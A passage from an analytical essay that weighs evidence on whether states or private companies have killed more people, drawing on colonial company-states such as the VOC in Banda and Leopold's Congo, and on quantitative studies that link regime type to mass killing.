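American environmental law allows the nearest thing to a like-for-like test, because it sets the same limits for a city's power plant as for a company's. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how often public and private facilities broke the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act records covered 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the utilities.

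They expected governments to do worse. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one may have to persuade politicians to raise charges. Regulators also have less power over public bodies, because they can threaten to close a company but can hardly threaten to close a city's only water supplier.

The statistical models compared public and private facilities while allowing for differences between states and years. They also adjusted for each facility's earlier violations, features such as its size or water source, and local poverty and unemployment.

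| Outcome | Average for all facilities | Difference if government-owned |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air-pollution rules during the year | 11% | 1 percentage point higher, or about 9% |
| Serious air-pollution violator during the year | 5% | 1 percentage point higher, or about 20% |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 0.02 higher, or 14% |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 0.18 higher, or 29% |

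Monitoring violations include taking too few water samples or reporting problems late. They are probably the best measure of how well a utility is managed, because a utility can exceed a health limit just by drawing from a dirty river.

Regulators were also about 20 per cent less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that broke the air-pollution rules. Differences in other penalties were smaller and could have been due to chance.

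The effects are modest, and when Konisky and Teodoro included all types of large air polluter, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. They couldn't assign ownership at random, so public facilities may have had harder jobs in ways that their models didn't include. In an earlier study of water systems, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think the study's detailed results agree with theirs.

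Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act. But cities run most large sewage works, so public bodies would make up much of that list even if they were no more careless than companies.

These studies are evidence against the view that the profit motive makes private firms more careless than public bodies when both have the same regulator. They also suggest that organisations obey the law less when they are harder to punish, which fits the dominance explanation better than a simple contrast between states and firms. But the studies count violations, such as late water samples, and most violations kill nobody, so they are limited evidence about what drives mass killing.

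### Three ways of counting

The table applies three rules to the main cases. The first counts only intentional killing, the second adds deaths from coercion and deprivation, and the third also adds deaths from products and pollution. All figures are in millions.

| Case | Intentional killing only | Adding coercion and deprivation | Adding products and pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murders by governments, 1900–1987, Rummel's middle estimate | Under 129 | 169 | 169 |
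| China's famine, 1958–1962 | 0 | 27–38 | 27–38 |
| Excess deaths in British India, 1891–1920 | 0 | 0–50 | 0–50 |
| Atlantic slave trade, deaths at sea | Close to 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Tobacco, twentieth century | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **States, if India and the slave trade count as theirs** | Under 129 | 198–259 | 198–259 |
| **Firms, on the same assumption** | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 100 |
| **States, if India and the slave trade count as firms'** | Under 129 | 196–207 | 196–207 |
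| **Firms, on the same assumption** | Close to 0 | 2–52 | 102–152 |

The figure of 129 million is Rummel's total without the Soviet labour camps. It is an upper limit because it still includes camp deaths in other countries. The count for the famine in China is zero in the first column only if Mao's government didn't intend the deaths, and Rummel came to doubt that it didn't. The range for British India starts at zero because Roy may be right about the cause, and ends at the lower of Sullivan and Hickel's two estimates. The table leaves out deaths in Syria and Sudan because nobody has established how many are due to Lafarge or Lundin Oil.

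Under the first two rules, states account for far more deaths than firms, however one assigns the joint cases. Even if one blames firms for the slave trade and for 50 million deaths in India, governments have killed almost four times as many people. States would still account for more deaths if one used Rummel's low total of 72 million and left out China's famine.

Only the third rule can change the ranking. With Rummel's middle estimate, states still account for more deaths than tobacco over the century. With his low estimate, tobacco's 100 million deaths exceed the 72 million murders by states, but adding the lower figure for China's famine to the state total makes the two almost equal. Alcohol and polluted air would raise the total for firms further, but there is no comparable estimate of their deaths for the century.

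Whether deaths caused by state-owned firms are counted as state or private matters most when the totals are this close. If states had owned a third of the tobacco industry over the century, private companies would be responsible for about 67 million tobacco deaths, fewer than even Rummel's low estimate for governments.

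## What firms did when they had armies and territory

A few companies have commanded soldiers and governed people who could neither vote nor easily leave. If something about a firm, such as its interest in profit, keeps it from killing, these companies should have killed less than equally powerful states. If the selection argument is right and firms seem less violent mainly because states restrain them, these companies should have killed about as readily as states. This is a rough test, because the main examples come from colonial history and most of the companies had some help from a government.

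### What a charter granted

Monarchs and parliaments issued charters that gave groups of investors rights ordinary merchants lacked. The most valuable right was usually a monopoly on trade with a region. Governments granted monopolies because long voyages were costly and risky, and a company without competitors could pay for its own forts and warships. The Dutch East India Company's 1602 charter allowed the company, known as the VOC, to build forts, appoint governors, keep soldiers and sign treaties with Asian rulers in the name of the Dutch parliament.

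The English East India Company, founded in 1600, gained its powers in stages. According to Inkstick's *The Company and the State, Part I*, it gained the right to raise its own ships and soldiers and to make war and peace in 1661. The Crown gave it control over Bombay in 1669, and from 1677 it could mint money. It also collected taxes and ran courts. According to ProMarket, the politician Edmund Burke called it "a state in the disguise of a merchant" in 1788.

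The historian Philip Stern coined the term "company-state", according to a review in Connections. He argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the English East India Company was a kind of government long before it conquered large parts of India, because it already taxed people, managed public health and waged war. In *Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman compare it with other company-states and conclude that such companies, rather than sovereign states, drove European expansion. According to Blumlo's review of the book, they stress that these companies arose before Europeans clearly separated public from private bodies.

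Some company-states had checks on their leaders. Shareholders elected the English East India Company's directors, and its governor in Bengal could be outvoted by his council. But the people he ruled could not overrule him, and a letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach the directors in London.

### The Banda Islands, 1621

In the early seventeenth century, the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, were the world's only known source of nutmeg. By the usual estimate, about 15,000 people lived there, under local leaders called *orang kaya*. The Dutch East India Company (VOC) persuaded some of these leaders to sign treaties promising to sell spices only to the company. Many islanders kept selling to English and Asian traders, who often paid more and brought the rice the islands needed.

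In 1609, the Dutch admiral Pieter Verhoeven landed with soldiers to build a fort. Some *orang kaya* lured him to a meeting and killed him and 27 other Dutchmen. According to Histori Bersama, a website on Dutch colonial history, Verhoeven's secretary Jan Pieterszoon Coen witnessed the ambush. Coen later became the company's governor-general, and he believed it could secure a nutmeg monopoly only by expelling and eliminating the Bandanese. The directors in the Netherlands had written in 1615 that the company should defeat the islanders, kill or drive out their leaders and bring in new people.

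Coen invaded the main island in 1621 with about 1,600 European soldiers and a group of Japanese mercenaries. The *orang kaya* soon surrendered, but he accused them of plotting an attack, and his men tortured them to obtain confessions. Histori Bersama's *Banda* puts the number of leaders killed at 47. Company troops burnt villages and surrounded people who had fled into the hills, where many starved. The company enslaved many of the survivors. It then divided the land into plantations for Dutch settlers, who used slaves to work them.

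Historians disagree mainly about how many islanders died and how many escaped. They long believed that about 14,000 of the 15,000 died. *Conquest of the Banda Islands by the Vereenigde Oostindische Compagnie (1609–1621)* also puts the depopulation at about 90 per cent. In Histori Bersama's *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda*, the historian Marjolein van Pagee explains that she started her book on the conquest with the figure of 14,000 but abandoned it after three descendants told her their ancestors had left before the massacre. Another historian, Hans Straver, estimates that only 4,500 to 5,000 people lived on the main island and that about 2,500 of them died of hunger and disease.

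The killing ended because the company had won. The directors told Coen they would have preferred more moderation, but they kept the islands and later gave him a second term as governor-general.

### Bengal, 1770

In 1765, after the English company had defeated his forces, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions, where about 30 million people lived. Bengal's ruler, the nawab, remained responsible for courts and police, although he depended on the company for money and protection. The company therefore controlled the taxes and the strongest army without accepting a duty to look after the population. It used the taxes to pay its soldiers, buy cloth for sale in London and, from 1767, pay the British government £400,000 a year.

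The rains were poor in 1768 and failed in 1769. As people began to starve, the company bought rice for its troops, and critics accused its employees of hoarding grain to sell at a profit. The company cancelled less than 5 per cent of the land tax that year and raised the tax by 10 per cent for the next. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that the company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because officials had used force.

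Hastings estimated that a third of the people had died, which would be about 10 million. He had no census, and the historian Rajat Datta puts the toll at only about 1.2 million. The famine ended when the rains returned and farmers brought in a good harvest late in 1770. It continued to affect the company, which was close to bankruptcy by 1772. Parliament lent the company £1.4 million in return for some control over how it governed.

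The company did not want the famine, which began with a drought and killed people who paid its taxes. But it used its power to collect more tax when it could have suspended collection, as Indian rulers had sometimes done in bad years. The deaths that resulted from this choice were from deprivation rather than intentional killing.

### The Congo Free State

Leopold II wanted Belgium to have an empire, but the Belgian state refused to pay for one, according to History Today's *Belgium's Heart of Darkness*. So he acquired the Congo for himself in 1885. As Belgium's constitutional monarch, he could do little without his ministers and parliament, but he ruled the Congo absolutely, in effect as his private property.

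Leopold was short of money. In 1891 and 1892 he claimed the Congo's land and raw materials for his state, then leased large areas to private companies. The two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, began work in 1892, and Leopold held a majority stake in both. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) argues that he wanted the money mainly for political projects, such as expeditions to the Nile and grand buildings in Belgium.

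Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how the two companies worked. One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They counted the men in the nearby villages and demanded about four kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one area, men spent ten of every fourteen days in the forest collecting it. The agents earned more if they delivered more rubber.

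Each post had between 25 and 80 guards with rifles, and another 65 to 100 armed guards lived in the villages. The companies recruited guards from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to use violence. Guards flogged men who brought too little rubber, held their families hostage or killed them. For every bullet they used, guards had to turn in a human hand to prove they had not wasted it. If villagers fought back, Leopold's army helped the company.

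Nobody knows how many people died in the Congo Free State. Rummel used a figure of 10 million, which Lowes and Montero note would be about half the population. Modern estimates of the fall in population go as low as 1.2 million, according to *Atrocities in the Congo Free State* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Roes thinks an exact total can't be established, but he finds plenty of local evidence of massacres, hunger and depopulation, and notes that the crisis extended well beyond the rubber districts. Sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people, and forced labour and malnutrition made these diseases deadlier. The companies were responsible for only part of the toll, because state officials used the same methods in the areas the state ran itself.

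The need to keep workers alive did little to protect people in the Congo, because Abir and Anversoise had only a few years to make their money. The rubber vines usually died when collectors cut them, and growers elsewhere were planting rubber trees that would soon produce more cheaply. Agents on commission had even less reason to think about the future. By 1905, the vines in the upper Congo were nearly exhausted, and missionaries and campaigners had made the abuses an international scandal. Abir and Anversoise left in 1906, and Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908.

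### Comparing villages across the concession borders

Lowes and Montero also measured how company rule still affects people in the Congo. When Leopold granted the Abir and Anversoise concessions, Europeans knew so little about the interior that the contracts defined the borders by river basins. Similar villages a few kilometres apart could therefore fall on different sides of a border. If the villages on both sides were alike before 1892, the concessions probably caused any sudden difference at the border today.

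They first checked whether the two sides were alike, and found no significant jump at the border in features such as rainfall, malaria risk, earlier population density or losses to the slave trade. They then used household surveys from 2007 and 2014 to fit a separate trend on each side. The estimated effect is the gap between the two trends at the border. The table gives results for people living within 100 kilometres of the border.

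| Outcome | Average on both sides | Difference just inside a former concession |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 5.1 | 1.4 fewer |
| People who can read | 47% | 15 percentage points lower |
| Household wealth | – | About 26% lower |
| Women's height for their age | 26th percentile | 9 points lower |
| Children's height for their age | 25th percentile | 9 points lower |

The estimates for education, reading and wealth are larger when the comparison includes only villages closer to the border. Most other large river basins in the country have smaller gaps at their edges, so using river basins as borders probably doesn't explain the result. Migration could explain part of it if the most capable people fled, but Lowes and Montero calculate that a great many would have had to leave to explain all of it.

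The companies, which lasted only fourteen years, killed or replaced village chiefs who refused to enforce the quotas. In a survey of 520 people in the town of Gemena, those whose families came from inside a concession were 35 percentage points less likely to report that their home village elected its chief. Their chiefs also did less to maintain roads and schools.

The villages outside the concessions were also part of Leopold's state, so the gap measures the harm the companies added. But most of these villages were in a zone open to other traders, so the study doesn't show whether companies treated people worse than officials who collected rubber directly. It also measures how people live today, not how many died.

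### The Putumayo

The Peruvian Amazon Company had no charter. It collected rubber around the Putumayo river, in an area that Peru and Colombia both claimed but neither really governed. The Peruvian trader Julio César Arana built up the business, registered it in London in 1907 and recruited British directors. He used armed overseers, some of them from Barbados, to force the Huitoto and other indigenous peoples to collect the rubber. As in the Congo, the managers of the collecting stations earned a commission. They had people flogged, starved and shot, and burnt some alive.

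In 1909, a London magazine published the American engineer Walter Hardenburg's account of the killings. The Barbadians were British subjects, which gave the British government a reason to investigate. It sent Roger Casement, a consul who had already reported on the Congo. He concluded that at least 30,000 people had died in about twelve years, either from murder or from starvation that was often deliberate. Later estimates go up to 40,000 or more. All of them depend on rough guesses about how many people had lived there before.

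The scandal and competition from Asian plantations ruined the company, and a British court ordered its liquidation in 1913. A parliamentary committee criticised the British directors for negligence. Peruvian judges issued more than 200 arrest warrants, but most suspects escaped punishment, and Arana later became a senator.

The table compares the death tolls with each place's population. The percentages for Banda are based on an assumed population of 15,000, and the figure for the Putumayo is based on an estimate of 50,000.

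| Case | Years | Deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banda Islands | 1621 | 2,500–14,000 | 17–93% |
| Bengal | 1769–1770 | 1.2–10 million | 4–33% |
| Congo | About 1880–1920 | 1.2–10 million | Up to 50% |
| Putumayo | About 1900–1911 | 30,000–40,000 | More than half |

Rummel estimates that the Khmer Rouge killed 31 per cent of Cambodians. All four shares are larger than that on the highest estimates, though Bengal's is far smaller on the lowest. Much of the toll in Bengal and the Congo also came from disease and bad harvests, and the Congo's losses were spread over decades.

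### When a state took over

If company rule itself caused the killing, conditions should have improved when a state took over. In the Congo, they improved slowly. The Belgian law of 1908 banned forced labour for private companies, but Van Oost and Henriet find in *After Red Rubber* that the Lomami Company kept sending armed men into villages in the Aruwimi district to demand rubber. The company had 43 agents there, more than the state had officials. In 1912, the district's chief administrator complained that the company was "a true state within a state".

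The state's own forces also carried out massacres. In April 1910, the district commissioner, Lund, ordered soldiers to kill as many villagers as they could around a police post at Lokilo. They killed 167 men, women and children. Another operation in the district that year killed 258 people.

The main change under Belgian rule was that abuses were now investigated. Belgium's parliament supervised the colony, and foreign campaigners were still watching it. The governor-general ordered an inquiry into Lund's operation, and his successor told officials to win people's trust. In 1912, the authorities arrested five Lomami agents after British consuls complained. The state also phased out the rubber tax between 1910 and 1912, but by then hardly any wild rubber was left. Roes finds that the worst physical abuse gradually declined, although forced labour continued.

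In India, the Crown replaced the company in 1858, after a large rebellion. The change was limited, because British ministers had supervised the company's policies since 1784 and most of its officials kept their jobs. Raianu (2025) notes that Stern's book ends in the early nineteenth century, when the national state was already taking control of the empire. Major famines continued for decades under the Crown. The government had written rules on when to open relief works only from the 1880s, more than twenty years after the takeover. These rules probably saved lives.

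The Dutch state had taken over the VOC's possessions by 1800, after the company failed. In 1830, the state introduced the Cultivation System on Java, which forced villagers to grow coffee, sugar and indigo for export. Villages were supposed to give up a fifth of their land, but officials, who earned a percentage of the crop much as the rubber agents did, often demanded more. By the 1850s, the profits provided about a third of the Dutch government's revenue. Around 1850, famine struck parts of central Java where villagers had spent too much time on export crops.

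In a 2022 study, the economic historians Pim de Zwart, Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Auke Rijpma found that death rates on Java were higher where the state demanded more labour. They estimate that mortality would have been 10 to 30 per cent higher by the late 1870s if this forced-labour system had not ended. Java is good evidence that a state can behave much like a rubber company when it wants revenue from people who have no say in how they are ruled. The Javanese system was less violent than the one in the Congo, and critics in the Dutch parliament helped to end it by about 1870.

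Evidence from Java also suggests that the type of product mattered. The economists Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken found that places near the old sugar factories are more industrialised today, the opposite of the pattern in the Congo. Sugar required mills and roads, which remained useful, whereas collecting wild rubber required little but labour.

### Private military companies

Modern private military companies sell armed force, usually to governments. The best-known is the Wagner Group, which the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin financed and led. It fought for Russia in Ukraine and Syria. It also fought for governments in several African countries, where companies linked to Prigozhin gained access to gold and diamonds.

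Wagner's men killed many civilians. The United Nations human rights office concluded that Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022, but it could not say how many each force had killed. Witnesses and governments widely identified the foreign fighters as Wagner's. In a 2022 analysis, the conflict monitor ACLED found that attacks on civilians made up 52 per cent of the violent events involving Wagner in the Central African Republic and 71 per cent of those in Mali.

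The company depended on the Russian state for weapons, transport and money. President Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that the government had paid it 86 billion roubles in one year. Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow in June 2023, in a mutiny that lasted about a day. He died in a plane crash two months later, and the defence ministry absorbed much of the business. The Africa Corps, which the ministry controls, took over in Mali in 2025. Refugees later told the Associated Press that it was committing similar abuses, so direct state control doesn't seem to have ended them.

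Other companies killed far fewer people. Guards from the American company Blackwater shot dead 17 civilians in Baghdad in 2007. An American court convicted four of the guards, and President Donald Trump pardoned them in 2020. Executive Outcomes, a South African company, fought rebels in Sierra Leone in 1995 and 1996, and nobody has documented a massacre by its men on the scale of Moura. None of these companies ruled territory as the VOC did, so they are weaker evidence about dominance than the colonial cases.

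### Were the companies really arms of the state?

Defenders of private firms can blame the states that backed the company-states. Governments wrote the companies' charters and could change them. According to Reviews in History, the English company turned to the navy for help in the 1690s, and Parliament created a rival that later merged with it. Leopold's army put down revolts against Abir, and Wagner could hardly have operated without Russia's support.

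But the companies often decided for themselves when to use force. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Phillips and Sharman think company-states had considerable, though fluctuating, autonomy. In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, Srivastava examined records of 16,740 meetings of the English company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. As the company won wars, it increasingly treated its authority as its own right rather than a privilege granted by Crown and Parliament.

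The objection is strongest for the Congo, where one man controlled both the state and the companies, and weakest for the Putumayo, where no state was in real control. Governments that supported the companies share the blame, but the companies would not necessarily have been gentler without that support. In Banda and Bengal, company officials made the main decisions for commercial reasons.

### Could racism explain the violence?

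In all four colonial cases, the people in charge regarded their victims as inferior, and European courts and newspapers took little interest in them. This probably made the killing easier. But officials of colonial states were often just as racist, so racism better explains why both companies and states killed in the colonies than it explains any difference between them.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold's incentives explain more of his conduct than his racism does. Leopold needed broad support to rule Belgium, where his reign brought more voting rights and limits on child labour, but only a few soldiers and agents to rule the Congo. This fits the dominance explanation, but the comparison can't rule out racism, because his Belgian subjects were white and his Congolese subjects were black.

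The VOC also used torture against Europeans. In 1623, its officials on the island of Ambon tortured and executed ten English merchants whom they accused of plotting to seize a fort. England demanded compensation for decades and got it in 1654, after defeating the Dutch in a war. The Bandanese had no state to act for them. The Ambon case suggests that a state's protection mattered as well as race, though far fewer people died there than on Banda.

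### Companies that did not commit massacres

The four colonial cases are among the worst, so on their own they make company rule seem deadlier than it usually was. The Hudson's Bay Company had a royal charter over a large part of what is now Canada from 1670 to 1870 and committed no massacre on the scale of Banda. It depended on indigenous trappers for furs and sold them guns, so it had little reason to kill them and would have found it hard to. Whites Writing Whiteness' *The company-state and sovereignty* also stresses that company-states ruled in very different ways.

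The United Fruit Company, an American firm, controlled large banana plantations in Costa Rica. The economists Esteban Méndez-Chacón and Diana Van Patten compared areas on both sides of the boundary of the company's land, much as Lowes and Montero did in the Congo. They found that people in the company's former territory have been better off than people just outside it. Workers could leave for other plantations, so the company had to provide housing, schools and hospitals to keep them. The opposite results in the two countries are evidence that workers' freedom to leave matters more than whether their employer is a private company.

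Nobody has compiled a complete list of armed companies and their killings, so it is impossible to say whether they committed mass killing more or less often than states with similar power. The selection argument's final conclusion, that a dominant firm would be about as likely to kill as a dominant state, therefore remains unproven. But the killings in the Banda Islands and the Putumayo show that the pursuit of profit does not reliably prevent firms from committing mass killing. In both places, killing or terror helped the company get what it wanted, and the victims had little chance of resisting or finding a court that would protect them.

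## Does regime type predict mass killing?

There have been too few armed companies for statistical tests, but researchers have data on governments going back two centuries. Many have used these data to test whether autocracies kill more people than democracies. They mostly agree that well-established democracies rarely commit mass killings of their own citizens, but disagree about how much democracy itself explains this, because these countries also tend to be rich and free of civil war.

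### Rummel's regressions

Rummel scored regimes on his scale of power, from liberal democracy to totalitarian rule, and compared the scores with how many of its own subjects each regime had murdered. He used logarithms of the death tolls, so that each tenfold increase counted equally and the Soviet Union's toll would not dominate the result. *Statistics of Democide* gives a correlation of 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in power account for about a quarter of the variation in domestic killing.

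In Rummel's sample, killing rose most steeply near the totalitarian end of the scale. Fifteen of the most democratic regimes had killed fewer than 1,000 of their own subjects, compared with one of the most totalitarian. When Rummel added measures of war, rebellion, wealth and ethnic diversity, the regime's power remained the best predictor of killing.

Errors in his death tolls probably don't explain this pattern. His high total for democracies is below his low total for authoritarian regimes, and his high total for authoritarian regimes is below his low total for totalitarian ones. The order would be reversed only if his sources were badly wrong in opposite directions for different kinds of regime.

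Rummel's choice of sample is a bigger problem. He analysed 214 of his 432 regimes: all 141 that had committed democide, and 73 others picked to represent a range of cultures and political systems. The 141 make up two-thirds of the sample but one-third of all regimes, so the correlation may not be equally strong among governments in general. Rummel also added up each regime's killing over its whole lifetime, so his results don't show whether a rise in power came before the killing.

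### Upheaval and guerrilla war

Krain (1997), in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, argued that sudden political openings, such as civil wars and coups, predict genocide and politicide better than the concentration of power does. He reasoned that these events unsettle a government and give new leaders both a reason and a chance to eliminate their opponents. He tested this on killings that began between 1948 and 1982 and found that civil war was the most consistent predictor, while other openings mattered mostly in combination. He also reported that openings best explain how severe the killing becomes.

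The type of war matters too. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was much more likely when a government was fighting guerrillas. An army that can't find the fighters may attack the villages that feed and shelter them. The risk was highest when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the government. Like Valentino's early book, the study used a threshold of 50,000 deaths, so it doesn't cover smaller massacres.

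These findings weaken Rummel's claim that power is the main cause, but they don't rule out an effect of regime type. Dictators may provoke the revolts they suppress. War alone doesn't explain when killing starts, either. In Guatemala, according to Harff, revolutionary war began in 1966, but the killing of leftists became systematic only after General Lucas García became president in 1978.

### Autocracy after a state has failed

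Harff tried to separate the effect of regime type from that of upheaval by comparing only countries that were already in an internal war or whose regime had collapsed. Comparing Rwanda with France, which was at peace, would mainly have shown the effect of upheaval. She found 126 of these crises between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or politicide. She used logistic regression to estimate how much each condition changed the odds of genocide or politicide when the other conditions stayed the same.

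Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a country has a 2 per cent risk of genocide, the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Harff estimates an odds ratio of 3.5 for autocracy, which would raise those odds to about 0.071. Dividing 0.071 by 1.071 gives a risk of about 6.7 per cent. Over 93 per cent of autocracies with that risk would therefore not commit genocide.

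An odds ratio of 3.5 can mean much less than a 3.5-fold increase in risk. A risk of 50 per cent, for example, would rise only to 78 per cent.

The table shows the six conditions in Harff's model. The last column gives the risk for a country in crisis that has only that condition. Without any of them, the risk is 2.8 per cent.

| Condition | Odds ratio | Risk with this condition alone |
|---|---|---|
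| Autocracy | 3.5 | 9.0% |
| An earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.4 | 9.0% |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 | 7.0% |
| Rulers who come mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.6 | 6.9% |
| Rulers with an exclusionary ideology | 2.6 | 6.9% |
| Severe upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.7 | 4.7% |

Autocracy adds more to the risk when other conditions are present. A country with severe past upheaval and little trade has an 11 per cent risk, or 30 per cent if it is also an autocracy. With all six conditions, the risk is 90 per cent.

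These estimates are rough because they rest on only 35 cases of killing. Harff's reported significance level for autocracy implies that the true odds ratio could plausibly be between about 1.1 and 10. She also tried several ways of separating democracies from autocracies and reported the one that predicted best, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

Her model flagged 26 of the 35 crises that led to genocide or politicide, but also 25 of the 91 that did not. Only about half of its warnings were therefore right, even for the cases she had used to build it. In *New Lessons Learned*, Hazlett (2011) tested the model on more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment.

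The odds ratio also doesn't account for how often each kind of regime enters a crisis. Harff notes that full democracies rarely have crises, but that partial democracies, especially poor ones, have them substantially more often than autocracies. Suppose that 2 per cent of autocracies and 6 per cent of partial democracies enter a crisis each year, and that genocide follows in 30 per cent of the autocracies' crises and 11 per cent of the partial democracies'. The yearly risk of genocide would then be about 6 in 1,000 for autocracies and 7 in 1,000 for partial democracies. Partial democracy could therefore reduce the risk of genocide during a crisis without reducing a country's overall risk.

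*Why Genocide Occurs* (2016) uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions instead of estimating a separate effect for each. Among 139 cases, autocracy was sufficient for genocide only when the ethnicity of the ruling elite was a political issue and the country also had either an exclusionary ideology or an upheaval. This fits Harff's view that a regime's power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. She gives Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as examples of harsh autocracies that have killed relatively few people.

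### Why the answer changes with the dataset

Researchers disagree partly because they use different lists of killings. Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, ran the same kind of analysis on Rummel's list of democides and Harff's list of genocides and politicides. They estimated how different factors change the chance that killing begins in a given country and year. Regime type generally had a significant effect on the onset of democide, but not of genocide and politicide.

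The most likely reason is that the lists cover different kinds of killing. Rummel's list includes the deaths of prisoners and individual dissidents, whom a police state can kill in peacetime, whereas nearly all the episodes on Harff's list began during or just after an upheaval. Regime type may explain peacetime killing well but explain less once a war has begun. A real effect is also harder to detect in a list with few cases.

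Researchers also disagree about when episodes began. The Political Instability Task Force dates one in Sudan from 1956 to 1972, the whole of the country's first civil war. Butcher and colleagues found only two events in that war that met their definition of targeted mass killing, the 1965 massacres in the cities of Juba and Wau. The two lists give the same onset for only 24 episodes. The choice of starting date can change which government, and so which type of regime, was in power when an episode began.

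Butcher and colleagues analysed several lists for 1946 to 2016 to see how much these choices matter. They compared three types of regime with closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for their leaders. Electoral autocracies hold unfair multiparty elections, while liberal democracies have fair elections and strong legal limits on the government. The table shows their results converted to odds ratios, so a figure below 1 means lower odds than in a closed autocracy. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if regime type made no difference.

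| Killing that began | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy | Liberal democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored mass killing | 1.7* | 0.2* | No usable estimate |
| Genocide or politicide, Task Force list | 1.2 | No usable estimate | No usable estimate |
| Genocide or politicide, Butcher and colleagues' list | 1.7 | 0.5 | No usable estimate |
| Targeted mass killing by governments | 1.1 | 0.3* | No usable estimate |
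| Targeted mass killing by non-state groups | 5.9* | 9.5* | 1.5 |

Regime type seems to be associated with targeted mass killing by governments, although Butcher and colleagues conclude that the association is not significant. In their results, electoral democracies have about a quarter of the odds of closed autocracies, and the difference is statistically significant. The model gives no usable estimate for liberal democracies, which usually happens when a group contains no cases. A standard significance test can't use such a result, but 70 years without a case are still evidence that liberal democracies are safer.

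Non-state groups show the opposite pattern. The odds that rebels or militias will start a targeted mass killing are over nine times as high in an electoral democracy as in a closed autocracy. Many electoral democracies have weak police and armies, while a closed autocracy may crush armed groups before they can kill many people. Journalists can also report massacres more freely in a democracy, so part of the difference may come from better records. In 1995, the sociologist Helen Fein used the phrase "more murder in the middle" to mean that regimes between full democracy and full autocracy were the most dangerous. In these data, her claim holds mainly for killing by non-state groups.

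### How much democracy is enough

In a 2004 study of 147 countries from 1976 to 1996, the political scientists Christian Davenport and David Armstrong tested whether every step away from dictatorship reduces repression. They measured repression by abuses such as torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings. Their methods could detect a curve or a sudden change, instead of assuming that each step had the same effect.

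One study found that, on a ten-point scale of democracy, an increase made no measurable difference to repression until a country reached about 8. Above that level, more democracy went with less repression. A dictatorship that introduces flawed elections may therefore be no less repressive than before.

This is consistent with Harff, who grouped partial and full democracies together and found a lower risk than in autocracies. Davenport and Armstrong studied repression, which includes many abuses that kill nobody, while Harff studied attempts to destroy whole groups. A partial democracy may torture prisoners as often as a dictatorship but still be less likely to commit genocide. But if the threshold also applies to killing, Harff's average for all democracies would overstate the safety of partial ones and understate that of full ones.

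The economists William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat found a similar pattern for mass killing in a 2006 study covering 1820 to 1998. Mass killings were less likely at very high levels of democracy, but the risk did not fall steadily as democracy increased. They were most likely in countries with middle incomes, possibly because very poor governments can't organise large campaigns and people in rich countries have more to lose from violence. Those that occurred in the richest and most democratic countries had relatively few victims.

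### People who can't vote

In all these studies, most of the killing happened inside the killers' own country. Elections seem to protect foreigners much less than citizens, as the regime-type explanation predicts. Rummel found that the killing of foreigners was largely unrelated to a regime's power score, although power was the best predictor of killing at home.

In a 2006 study of wars between states from 1816 to 2003, the political scientist Alexander Downes found that governments target enemy civilians mainly when a war becomes a long and costly stalemate, or when they want to annex land. In long wars, democracies were somewhat more likely than autocracies to target civilians. He argues that elected leaders want to limit their own side's casualties and need to win before voters lose patience. Bombing or blockading enemy civilians can look like a way to do both. One night in March 1945,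 for instance, American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo.

Voters may support such attacks. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran. About 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians if the alternative was an invasion in which 20,000 American soldiers would die. People might react differently to a real war, but these answers give little reason to expect voters to object.

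Elected governments have also killed people within their borders who could not vote. The Native population of California fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in the early 1870s, mostly because of disease, hunger and forced removal. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that settlers, militias and soldiers killed at least 9,500 to 16,000 Native Californians. State militias killed over 1,300 of them, the United States Army about 1,700, and vigilantes and other private individuals most of the rest.

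In California, elections seem to have encouraged the killing of Native people. The elected legislature spent or borrowed about $1.5 million for militia campaigns against them, and Congress later repaid much of it. State law prevented Native people from testifying against white people in court, so vigilantes had little to fear. Settlers who wanted land could vote for politicians who would help them take it, while Native people could not vote.

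Sudan's 1965 massacres fit the same pattern. The country had just held elections, but the government had postponed voting in the south because of the war. A few months later, soldiers killed civilians in Juba and Wau.

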